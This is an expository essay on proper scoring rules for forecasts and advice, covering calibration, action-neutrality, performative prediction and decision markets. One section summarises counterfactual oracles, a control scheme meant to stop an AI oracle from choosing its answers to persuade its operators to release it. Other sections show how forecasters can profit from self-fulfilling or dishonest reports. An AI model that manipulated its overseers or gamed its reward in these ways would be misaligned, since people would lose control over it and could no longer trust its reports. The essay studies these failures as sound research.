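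| Forecaster | Brier penalty | Rank | Average return (95% interval) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 (± 0.042) | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 2 | 0.864 (± 0.052) | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | 0.909 (± 0.101) | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | 0.883 (± 0.053) | 3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 5 | 0.805 (± 0.040) | 5 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | – | 0.899 (± 0.043) | – |

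The rankings agree on the best and worst of the five models, but Grok-4 drops from second to fourth. That may be chance, since the intervals for the three middle models overlap heavily. In Yang and colleagues' table, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the market on return, and neither breaks even, yet the team writes that the leading proprietary models consistently beat the market. About three-quarters of the events were sports, and other models have since overtaken all five.

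The pattern still roughly fits the theory. A forecaster who is much worse than another will usually do worse at most thresholds, and so score worse under almost any choice of weights. When two forecasters are nearly equally accurate, their ranking depends on where each makes mistakes.

### Forecasting for people the forecaster has never met

A good Brier score guarantees low average losses over an even spread of thresholds, but not low losses for any particular user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with an example. An event happens on exactly half of a long run of days. A forecaster always announces either 0 or 1, and is right 80 per cent of the time. Her average Brier penalty is 0.2, which is lower than the 0.25 of someone who says 0.5 every day.

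Now take a user who can bet on the event, winning 0.9 if it happens and losing 0.1 if it doesn't, or bet against it, winning 0.1 if it doesn't happen and losing 0.9 if it does. This user should bet on the event whenever its probability is at least 0.1. If she hears 0.5 every day, she always bets on the event and earns an average of 0.4. If she follows the forecaster, she earns

0.9 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3.

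She is worse off with the forecaster who has the better score, because that forecaster is overconfident. When the forecaster gives a probability of 0, the event still happens one time in five, which is often enough for this user to bet on it. Switching to another score wouldn't help, because for any bounded proper scoring rule, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that do about as well as the base rate under that rule and much worse under a different one.

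Calibration protects every user. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on about 30 per cent of the days when she says 30 per cent, and likewise for every other number she announces. Kleinberg and colleagues measure her calibration error by taking the gap between how many events she predicted and how many happened for each number she uses, then adding up these gaps. If a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a user who follows the forecasts can do worse than someone who knew only the base rate by at most four times this error.

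This protects against harm but doesn't guarantee help. In the frost example, an adviser who says 0.1 every evening is perfectly calibrated, yet the farmer who listens loses 10 a night, the same as she would without advice.

Calibration is also stricter than users need, because tiny changes to the forecasts can ruin it while barely affecting anyone's decisions. *U-Calibration* therefore proposes measuring the worst regret over all bounded proper scoring rules, and so over all users. The paper gives a forecasting method that keeps this regret to the order of √T after T days, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. For ordinary calibration error, no method can guarantee growth slower than about T^0.528, and the best guarantee the paper cites is T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the √T and T^(2/3) guarantees are 100 and about 464 after 10,000 days.

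Checking only scores whose graph has a single bend, like the frost score, is enough to approximate the test. The worst result among these scores is within a factor of two of the worst result over all users, so a forecaster who serves every farmer choosing between two actions well cannot serve anyone else very badly. This shortcut does not work with more than two outcomes. A forecaster of frost, rain, hail and dry weather can be well calibrated on each separately and still mislead a user whose choice depends on several at once.

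### What the farmer gives up by asking for a forecast

With a forecast, the farmer also doesn't need to tell the adviser what her crop is worth, and she can combine the forecast with what she knows herself. Suppose she feels a breeze, and breezes are 3/8 as common before frost as before a mild night. A forecast of 0.4 then falls to 0.2, and she should leave the crop. A forecast of 0.9 falls only to about 0.77, and she should still protect it. The adviser could have recommended protecting the crop in either case, so she couldn't tell from the recommendation alone whether the breeze should change her decision.

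The Brier score's drawback is that it gives the adviser a weaker incentive at the farmer's own threshold. Suppose the gap between the best and worst possible payments is 100 under either score, and the adviser believes 0.4 but would like her to leave the crop. Under the decision-value score, saying "leave it" costs the adviser 10 in expected payment. Under the Brier score, reporting a number just below 0.3 is enough, and that costs about 100 × 0.1², or 1. In general, if the adviser's belief is a distance d from her threshold, pushing her across it costs 100d under the decision-value score and 100d² under the Brier score, so the decision-value score always deters this more. The Brier score spreads its incentives over every possible threshold, most of which are irrelevant to this farmer.

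### How people respond to recommendations and probabilities

All of this assumes that the farmer acts sensibly on what she hears. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether people do, using a problem almost identical to the frost one. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others. All of them knew that losses would happen about half the time. Some learned nothing else, while others saw the exact probability of a loss in that round, a recommendation, or both. Each of the eight combinations of cost and information had 30 students, who earned real money according to how they did.

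The recommendation was always the action with the higher expected value, and students read in the instructions that following it would earn the most on average. It was in principle as good as the probability, but the results depended on whether it agreed with what the student would have done anyway. The sensible default is to take the risk when the cost is 75 and to pay when it is 25. The researchers call this default the status quo action and the alternative the siren action. The table gives the percentage of the time students took the best action.

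| Information | Status quo action best, cost 75 | Status quo action best, cost 25 | Siren action best, cost 75 | Siren action best, cost 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77 | 70 | 22 | 28 |
| Recommendation | 86 | 87 | 62 | 68 |
| Probability | 81 | 78 | 88 | 94 |
| Both | 83 | 83 | 82 | 91 |

Recommendations worked better for getting people to keep to their usual action, while probabilities worked much better for getting them to change it. Caution can't explain the difference, because the siren action was the safe one when the cost was 75 and the risky one when it was 25.

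Bolton and Katok point instead to false alarms. Even perfect advice often looks wrong afterwards, and the more false alarms students had seen, the less willing they were to take the siren action when it was best. In the researchers' statistical model, each earlier false alarm reduced the log-odds of taking it by 0.07 for students who saw a probability and by 0.11 for those who saw only a recommendation. False alarms didn't make students less willing to follow advice to stay with the status quo.

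A second study, with 118 students and a cost of 75, tested whether it would help to explain how the recommendation followed from the probability and the costs. The explanation slightly weakened the effect of false alarms but, unlike showing the probability itself, didn't significantly change how often people took the best action.

Across all rounds, the formats differed less than the table might suggest. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the researchers' benchmark implies, the status quo action was best three times in four. On that assumption, students took the best action in roughly 80 to 83 per cent of rounds with a recommendation, 82 or 83 per cent with a probability, and 83 to 85 per cent with both. But a recommendation alone did worst when the status quo action was not best. Those cases matter because a farmer who normally leaves her crop unprotected pays an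 adviser mainly to identify the unusual nights when she should protect it.

The experiment was limited because the stakes were small, losses were much more common than frost usually is, and the forecasts were always honest. Every student with the same cost also needed the same advice. The researchers note that a recommendation can be right for one user and wrong for another, but they do not address that problem.

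A farmer who wants both a recommendation and a probability can pay the decision-value score for the recommendation and subtract a small multiple of the Brier penalty for the stated probability, say 10(q − y)². The adviser then expects to earn the most by recommending the best action and reporting its true belief. At a belief of 0.4, recommending the best action still earns it 10 more in expectation than recommending the other. In terms of Schervish's weights, the farmer has kept the spike at 0.3 and added a small weight at every other probability, which makes the forecast payment strictly proper. An adviser that believes 0.4 would now expect to lose about 3 by saying 0.95, where before it would have lost nothing. It would lose only 0.1 by saying 0.5, however, so a slight reason to sound more certain could still distort the number.

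## What does action-neutrality assume, and when does it hold?

All the scores in the frost example, for actions and for probabilities, rely on the adviser having no effect on the weather. In medicine, investment and public policy, advice usually affects the outcome. In an invented example, a doctor asks an adviser whether to treat a patient, who will recover with probability 0.9 with treatment and 0.3 without it. Recovery is worth 1, and treatment subtracts 0.2. Treating is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and not treating is worth 0.3, so faithful advice is "treat".

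Della Penna states action-neutrality as Assumption 1. With the signals of all the advisers held fixed, it requires that, for every value y of the label Y° and any two reports r and r′ from the adviser being paid,

P(Y° = y | all signals, r) = P(Y° = y | all signals, r′).

Action-neutrality allows reports and labels to be correlated. Frost follows 40 per cent of the adviser's warnings and about 5 per cent of its other reports, because the adviser looks at the sky before reporting. So comparing nights with and without warnings does not test the assumption. A test has to vary the report while the adviser's information stays the same.

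Theorists have long relied on an assumption similar to action-neutrality. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote McCarthy's assumption from 1956 that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". This is stronger than action-neutrality because it also rules out influence by a principal who ignores the forecast.

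Assumption 1 can fail even when the report is hidden from whoever records the label. Della Penna requires that concealment separately, as conditional influence-freedom: given the principal's decision, the other advisers' evidence, outside data and chance, the adviser's own report must not be an input to the label. Suppose a laboratory that never sees the report tests whether the patient has recovered. Among treated patients the test finds recovery nine times in ten, whatever the adviser said, so conditional influence-freedom holds. But if the doctor follows the advice, a label of "recovered" is three times as likely after "treat" as after "do not treat". Assumption 1 therefore fails, because the report affects the label through the decision.

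Della Penna also gives a version meant to be equivalent, in which the label may depend only on parts of the decision that the report cannot change. This condition is sufficient for action-neutrality but not necessary. If the doctor were choosing between two drugs with the same recovery rate, the report could determine which drug the patient took without changing the distribution of the label.

### How the decision carries the report into the label

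In the treatment example, the action changes the outcome because the drug cures a patient who would have stayed ill. The count of dead blossom in the heated orchard had the same problem, since the heating affected how much blossom died.

In other cases the action changes only which outcome people see. Suppose an oil company can drill at one of two sites, and the chance of oil is 0.5 at the northern site and 0.25 at the southern one. The adviser's report doesn't affect whether there is oil at either site. But if the company drills where the adviser suggests and the label is whether the drill struck oil, recommending the northern site instead of the southern one raises the probability of a strike from 0.25 to 0.5, so Assumption 1 fails here too.

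The two cases need different remedies because the company can get the missing result by drilling a second hole, but the doctor cannot treat a patient and then go back to see how the same patient would have done untreated.

### When a report changes events by being known

A report can also affect the label by influencing people other than the principal. Suppose an adviser can recommend buying a share or leaving it alone. Buying gains 10 if the price rises and loses 10 if it falls, and leaving it is worth 0. The adviser puts the chance of a rise at 0.45, so buying has an expected value of −1. If it publishes "buy" and enough readers act on it to raise the chance to 0.6, the expected score becomes 2. The adviser then does best by recommending a share it would have advised against in private. It is also unclear which recommendation is faithful, since the adviser's belief about the price depends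 on what it recommends.

Researchers call forecasts of this kind performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines them as predictions that can change the reality they are about, and so falsify or fulfil themselves. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid the road, and a forecast of a bank run can cause one. Economists discussed the problem before it had this name. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that the effect of forecasts on the economy made economic forecasting futile. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that one can in principle find a forecast that equals the outcome it causes.

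A forecast that stays correct after people respond to it may not exist if their response changes abruptly. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above one half then leads to few cases, and any forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no single probability is correct. A separate forecast for each policy can be correct, because "many cases without distancing, few with it" remains true whatever the government does.

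If the response is continuous, an accurate forecast always exists, but the adviser may not want to give it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write f(q) for the probability that an expert believes an event will have once it has announced q. A forecast is honest if f(q) = q, so that the expert still believes it after saying it. One of their examples is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, with

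f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

This has three honest forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the newspaper pays the expert by the single-probability version of the Brier score. The expected penalty for announcing q is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

A frost forecaster controls only the first part, but this expert can also reduce the second by choosing a forecast that makes the event more predictable.

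| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The expert does best by announcing that a run is certain. This announcement is slightly dishonest, and it is very harmful because a different, honest forecast would have kept the probability of a run at 0.1.

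Calculus gives a simple rule for smaller distortions. Wherever the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the penalty to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − ½),

where f′(q) is the rate at which the forecast moves the event. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the expert exaggerates away from one half. Suppose 0.7 is the only honest forecast, and each point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true probability. The best forecast is then about 0.77, and the event has a probability of about 0.71. The expert gains little from this, as its expected penalty falls only from 0.210 to 0.207.

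Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one, even when there is exactly one honest forecast and the response to what the expert says is damped. They also show that if the response function is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the probability that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal is zero.

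For two outcomes and the Brier score, the best forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from one half. An institution can therefore limit this error by limiting how strongly people react to the forecast. With two outcomes, it can also make the error as small as it likes by choosing a suitable scoring rule. But the penalty for the same small misstatement must then be far larger at some probabilities than at others, and the ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that anyone would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, the worst-case error under any proper scoring rule has a lower bound, which is proportional to the strength of the forecast's influence when that influence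 is weak.

In the simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10 across the 948 runs that finished. The linear responses are a toy model, and nobody knows how closely they match the way real audiences respond.

Another approach is to train the forecaster on outcomes without rewarding it for influencing them. It announces a forecast, adjusts it to fit the results it produced, and repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to an honest forecast, but which one depends on the starting point. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts just below 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts just above 0.6 drifts up to 0.9.

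A forecast can be honest in this sense and still be bad for the people it affects. Suppose the doctor treats only patients whose forecast chance of recovery is at least one half. For the same patient, a forecast of 0.9 leads to treatment and is correct, while a forecast of 0.3 leads to no treatment and is also correct, but leaves the patient 0.4 worse off in expected value. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) discuss this danger in medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that forecasts can match the resulting probabilities exactly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

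When the principal asks for a forecast for each action, as in the Covid example, the question no longer depends on how she responds. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that asking this way creates a new way to manipulate her. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with two roads. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there and send everyone to Route B, where forecasting is easier. Since nobody then drives on Route A, nobody discovers that the forecast for it was false.

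### Ways to secure the assumption

The simplest way to satisfy action-neutrality is to use an outcome that no action or announcement affects, such as the overnight temperature outside the orchard. Some other outcomes are nearly unaffected over short periods. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid forecasting project that looked only a short way ahead, on the grounds that new public health measures would barely change the numbers in that time. The short horizon makes the forecasts easier to score, but limits them to a period in which the government can do little about the epidemic.

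Another way is to record what each action would have yielded. For the patient, the label would be a pair: whether she would recover with treatment, and whether she would recover without it. An adviser that says "treat" gets the first result minus 0.2, and one that says "do not treat" gets the second. Their expected scores are 0.7 and 0.3 whatever the doctor does, because the doctor's decision affects which of the two results occurs but doesn't change the pair. A published report can still change the pair. If a patient feels better because she hears that the drug works, the recommendation has changed what treatment would yield.

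Nobody can observe the whole pair for a single patient, but a proxy fixed before the report can sometimes substitute for it. Suppose a laboratory tests whether this patient's illness responds to the drug and seals the result before the adviser reports. Neither the report nor the doctor's later decision can then change the result. If responders recover with probability 0.9 when treated and 0.3 otherwise, and treatment makes no difference to non-responders, the value table can list the value of each action for each test result. The adviser then has a reason to recommend what is best for the patient, provided that the test is sound. If the test often misclassifies patients and the table ignores this, the adviser scores best by predicting the test's result, including its errors.

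The doctor can also decide first and read the report afterwards. The report then can't affect the label through her decision, but it also comes too late to help this patient. The score might still help her decide whether to consult the adviser about the next one.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider AI oracles, systems that can act on the world only by answering questions. A capable oracle might choose its answers for their effect on the reader, for instance to persuade its operators to release it. To address this, they propose a way for people to read most of the oracle's answers while rewarding it only for the unread ones.

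Their counterfactual oracle works by lottery. With a small probability, an event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If E is the erasure, I_E equals 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, and S is the score, the reward is

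R = I_E × S.

The oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by reporting what it expects to happen in that case. This works only if the answer cannot influence the lottery or the automated judge. The operators must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because they would read the second answer and the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced.

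Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because publication changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them, and its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody had seen a forecast, the network correctly forecasts 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would be correct if published is 10.5.

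The oracle's readers learn what would have happened if they hadn't asked, which is often what they want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks hope that hearing the answer will keep it from coming true. It also describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users need not lose any answers.

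With real erasures, the incentive is weak unless the stakes are high. If the farmer erased one frost recommendation in a hundred and paid the decision-value score only then, the margin at a belief of 0.4 would fall from 10 to 0.1. She could restore the margin by multiplying the payments by 100, but the adviser would then earn nothing on most nights and very large amounts on a few.

The method also needs a suitable label after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that a prediction of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. That test is enough for a forecast about the treatment, but a recommendation also involves the alternative. If a doctor treats every patient whose report was erased, she never observes what happens to such patients without treatment.

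### Why action-neutrality is not enough

Suppose the doctor treats every patient, whatever the adviser says. Recovery then has a probability of 0.9 after every report, so the label satisfies Assumption 1. The adviser's score comes from this table:

| Recommended action | Patient recovers | Patient does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Do not treat | 1 | 0 |

"Treat" has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7, and "do not treat" has an expected score of 0.9. The adviser does best by advising against a treatment that triples the patient's chance of recovery, because it gets credit for the recovery without the cost of the drug. This is true whatever the adviser believes about the patient, since "do not treat" scores 0.2 more whether or not the patient recovers. When one recommendation scores higher under every outcome, that is a warning sign a principal can check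 for before paying anyone.

This example does not formally contradict Corollary 2, Della Penna's result that faithful advice is a best response, because it fails the corollary's last condition. That condition requires the faithful action to have the highest expected value when measured against the label, and here "treat" does not. Della Penna calls y a state. A state, such as the temperature, is the same whichever action the principal takes, but recovery depends on the action. The entry for "do not treat" and "recovers" describes a patient who got better without the drug, but the score applies it to a patient who got better because of the drug.

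The label must therefore be action-complete as well as action-neutral, meaning it must record enough to determine what every available action would have yielded. Scoring a forecast doesn't require this. If the same doctor asks how likely the patient is to recover and pays by the Brier score, the adviser truthfully says 0.9, because the question is about what will happen, not what would have happened under another action.

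Boeken and colleagues overlook this problem in one remark. They prove that a score is proper if it equals the value of the action that the forecast implies is best, provided that the principal takes that action and the outcome given each action does not depend on the forecast. But they also say that the score stays aligned with the principal's interests however she chooses her action. A doctor who follows the advice one time in five and otherwise treats is a counterexample. Hearing "treat" is worth 0.7 to her, and hearing "do not treat" is worth 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, but the adviser expects a score of 0.78 for "do not treat" and 0.7 for "treat".

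More generally, let the doctor follow the advice with probability f and treat otherwise. After "treat" she always treats, and the adviser's expected score is 0.7. After "do not treat" she withholds treatment with probability f, so the expected score is

0.3f + 0.9(1 − f) = 0.9 − 0.6f.

"Treat" is at least as good for the adviser when 0.7 ≥ 0.9 − 0.6f, which means f ≥ 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the two reports tie.

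The doctor's habit of treating doesn't affect this threshold. If she leaves patients untreated whenever she ignores the advice, "treat" scores 0.1 + 0.6f and "do not treat" scores 0.3, so the tie is again at f = 1/3. In both cases, changing the report to "treat" raises the chance of treatment by f and the chance of recovery by 0.6f, but the full cost of 0.2 is subtracted from the adviser's score. The threshold is therefore the cost divided by the effect of treatment, or 0.2/0.6.

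Even above the threshold, some patients get bad advice. Suppose the doctor follows advice half the time, and patients differ in how much treatment raises their chance of recovery. She should treat anyone whose chance would rise by more than 0.2. The adviser recommends treatment only when half the rise exceeds 0.2, so it advises against treatment for any patient whose chance would rise by between 0.2 and 0.4.

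The adviser's incentive to give faithful advice gets stronger as the doctor follows the advice more often, even though the report then has more influence on the label. When she always follows it, action-neutrality fails badly, but faithful advice has its full margin of 0.4 because the adviser receives exactly the value that its recommendation produces. The table compares this with the frost example, in which the adviser gives frost a probability of 0.4.

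| Label | Is the advice followed? | Action-neutral? | Action-complete? | Expected score, faithful advice | Expected score, other advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, which no action affects | Always | Yes | Yes | −30 | −40 |
| Frost, which no action affects | Never | Yes | Yes | −30 | −40 |
| Recovery, which treatment affects | Always | No | No | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Recovery, which treatment affects | Half the time, otherwise treats | No | No | 0.7 | 0.6 |
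| Recovery, which treatment affects | Never, always treats | Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Recovery with and without treatment | Always or never | Yes | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |

When the label is recovery alone, the adviser's choice depends on how often it expects the doctor to follow its advice, and that expectation can be self-fulfilling. If it expects her to follow the advice, it recommends treatment for the patients who need it, so she has good reason to follow it. If it expects her to ignore the advice, it recommends against treating anyone, so she learns nothing from it and is right to ignore it.

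## What if the advice is always followed and only its result is seen?

A company that always builds the power station its adviser recommends learns how that station performs, but never how the alternative would have performed. The adviser's report then determines which result becomes the label, so action-neutrality fails. Paying the adviser for accurate forecasts can therefore give it a reason to lie, but paying it a share of the profit still gives it a reason to recommend the best project.

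### How a false forecast can earn more than a true one

In 1999 Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of every available action before the decision maker picks one. According to Chen and colleagues, he suggested scoring the forecasts for the chosen action in the usual way and voiding the rest. They show what goes wrong using the example of a company that will build either a solar or a wind project, whichever has the better chance of profit in the final market forecast. The last expert to trade agrees with the market's forecast for wind but thinks its forecast for solar is much too high.

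| Project | Chance of profit, current market forecast | Chance of profit, last expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The market pays each expert for the improvement over the previous forecast, measured by the quadratic score, which is 1 minus Brier's original penalty. If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company builds wind. The expert earns nothing because the wind forecast did not change.

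It does better by also claiming that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then builds solar. A solar forecast of 1/3 scores 1/9 if the project makes a profit and 7/9 if it makes a loss, and the old forecast of 2/3 scores the reverse. The expert's expected gain is

1/3 × (1/9 − 7/9) + 2/3 × (7/9 − 1/9) = 2/9.

The expert isn't penalised for lying about wind, because the company won't build the wind farm that could expose the lie. Any figure for wind below 1/3 would have led the company to choose solar. The company would have built solar without the expert's help, so it has paid for an accurate solar forecast and still made the worse choice, with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

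The same thing can happen with a single forecaster and no market. Othman and Sandholm, who first noticed the problem in 2010, gave an example that Hudson repeats. One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. The principal takes the action with the better forecast and pays the forecaster the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. An honest forecaster expects ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it instead reports 0.2 for the first action, the principal takes the second, and the forecaster expects 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or about −0.56. The forecaster prefers the worse action because its outcome is easier to predict.

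Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the names "profit" and "loss" throughout would change no payment. Under a quasi-strictly proper rule, the forecaster gets the highest expected score only if its report leads the principal to the best action and gives accurate probabilities for that action's outcomes. Its forecasts for the other actions may be wrong.

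Suppose there are two outcomes, and let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast for an action that succeeds with probability q. Strictly rewarding accuracy requires G to curve upwards everywhere, and symmetry requires G(q) = G(1 − q), so G is lowest at one half. If the best action succeeds half the time, the forecaster therefore gets a higher expected score when the principal takes any worse action. It can bring this about by understating the best action's chance of success.

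The remedy is to drop the symmetry and pay extra for success. Let p be the reported chance of success for the chosen action, and let y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the company pays 1 for success and subtracts the single-probability Brier penalty:

y − (p − y)² = 2py − p².

An expert that believes the chance of profit is q maximises its expected score by reporting p = q, which gives q². This rises with q, so the expert also wants the company to choose the project with the highest chance of profit. It expects a score of 0.16 from wind and about 0.11 from solar, so it favours wind and truthfully reports a 2/5 chance of profit. Othman and Sandholm also found quasi-strictly proper rules for choices between actions with one good and one bad outcome.

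The reward for success must be large enough. If the company pays only 1/2 for success, an honest expert expects q² − q/2, which is negative for every q between 0 and 1/2. The expert would then rather recommend a project that is certain to fail, which pays 0, than a wind farm with a 2/5 chance of profit.

### Why a share of the profit still works

The problem disappears if the company asks only for a recommendation, always follows it, and pays the adviser a fixed share of the profit. The adviser then expects to earn the most by recommending the action with the highest expected profit.

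The recommendation still changes the label's probabilities, but in the right way. If the adviser says "wind", its pay depends on the chance that a wind farm makes a profit, which is what the company needs it to consider. For the same reason, the adviser in the treatment example had its full margin when the doctor always followed its advice. Action-neutrality therefore helps to guarantee faithful advice but isn't necessary for it.

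Della Penna describes advice that the principal always follows as a known boundary for ordinary proper scoring. The preprint lists several ways round it, including choosing actions at random, compensating advisers for private interests and scoring advisers jointly, and treats them all as ways to build an action-neutral or action-complete label. A share of the profit builds neither kind of label, but it fits the preprint's more general Proposition 2, which requires only that no departure from faithful advice raise the adviser's expected payoff once the effect on the decision is included.

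The adviser must be paid a share of what the principal cares about. Suppose a solar farm would sell 100 of electricity at a cost of 70, and a wind farm would sell 80 at a cost of 30. An adviser paid a share of the profit recommends wind, which makes 50 instead of 30, but one paid a share of the sales recommends solar because it sells more.

### Whose favourite action can an expert be paid to recommend?

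Paying the expert a share of the profit suits a company that wants the highest expected profit, but other principals may want something else. Chen and colleagues work out which principals can use payment to get a single expert to recommend the principal's favourite action. In their model, each action leads to a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and the principal ranks these lotteries. The expert recommends an action and forecasts its lottery. The principal takes that action and pays the expert based on the forecast and the outcome.

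Their theorem covers any choice between two or more actions. A payment rule that always leads the expert to recommend the principal's favourite action exists if and only if her preferences have a subdifferentiable convex weak utility representation. A weak utility representation gives every lottery a number, and if she strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one gets the higher number. It is convex if a mixture of two lotteries never gets a higher number than the average of their numbers, weighted in the proportions of the mixture. Subdifferentiability is a technical condition that a convex function can fail only at the edges, where some outcome has probability zero.

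Convexity requires that the principal never strictly prefer tossing a coin between two actions to taking the better one. Anyone who maximises expected value meets this condition, because the expected value of the coin toss is the average of the two actions' expected values. A parent with one sweet and two children might not, because a coin toss seems fairer than giving the sweet to either child. Convexity is somewhat stronger than this condition on coin tosses.

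Convexity is enough because any convex function G that represents the principal's preferences gives a proper scoring rule under which an honest forecast of lottery q has an expected score of G(q). Whatever action the expert recommends, it does best by forecasting honestly, so it recommends the principal's favourite action, the one whose lottery has the highest G.

For the converse, take any payment rule, and let W(q) be the most that an expert can expect to earn after recommending an action that leads to lottery q. For each fixed forecast, the expected payment is linear in q. W is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. If the principal's preferences have no suitable convex representation, W cannot represent them. So for some pair of lotteries, the principal strictly prefers one, but the expert can expect to earn at least as much from the other. An expert choosing between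 actions that lead to those lotteries has no reason to recommend the one she prefers.

The theorem also explains the problem with the quadratic score. Its G is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is highest when one outcome is certain. The quadratic score is therefore a good payment rule for a principal who wants the most predictable outcome, but few companies want that.

Chen and colleagues add that if G is strictly convex, the expert must also forecast the recommended action's whole lottery accurately to earn the most. A company that maximises expected profit can use a strictly convex G when there are only two outcomes, as the q² rule shows, but not when there are three. Suppose one project always breaks even and another gains 1 or loses 1 with equal probability, so the company values them equally. If the second project became slightly better, the expert would have to earn more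 from it than from the first, and if it became slightly worse, the expert would have to earn less. The expert must therefore earn the same from both projects as they stand. The same holds for any mixture of the two, so G is flat between them and cannot be strictly convex.

### Selling the expert shares in the decision

Oesterheld and Conitzer find the exact limit on what a principal can learn if they always follow an expert's recommendation and see only its result. The expert recommends an action, forecasts its outcomes, and is paid according to what they call a decision scoring rule. The rule is proper if some honest report maximizes the expert's expected payment.

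Their Theorem 3.1 compares the expert's true forecast for the recommended action with a false one that has the same expected utility. Under any proper rule, both earn the same expected payment. The theorem requires the expected utility to lie strictly between the worst and best possible values, and the false forecast must not rule out anything that could happen. The principal can therefore strictly reward the expert only for revealing the best action and its expected utility, not the variance of its utility or the chance of a particular outcome.

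Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the principal pays the expert for a forecast by the quadratic score, which is twice the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. There are m possible outcomes. The best action makes them all equally likely, and another action always leads to the same bad one. An honest forecast scores 2 − 1 = 1 for the bad action and 2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m for the best action. With ten outcomes, the expert expects 1 for recommending the bad action and 0.1 for recommending the best one.

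Adding the quadratic score as a bonus on top of a profit share reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the bonus is k times the score and the expert's share of the profit is c, the expert prefers the bad action whenever k(1 − 1/m) exceeds c times the difference in expected profit. A small bonus therefore distorts only decisions between actions with similar expected profits. The farmer in the frost example could safely combine a decision-value score with a Brier payment because no recommendation makes frost easier to predict.

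The second main result concerns the shape of the payment. Apart from degenerate cases, it must be affine in the utility that the principal obtains, which means that its graph against that utility is a straight line. In the simplest version, the payment is

f(μ) × y − g(μ),

where μ is the expected utility that the expert reports, y is the utility obtained, and f(μ) is never negative. A curved payment would change the expert's attitude to gambles. Suppose the company paid the square of its profit. A sure profit of 1.2 would bring the expert 1.44, while an even chance of 0 or 2 would bring it 2 on average, so it would recommend the gamble even though the gamble's expected profit is only 1.

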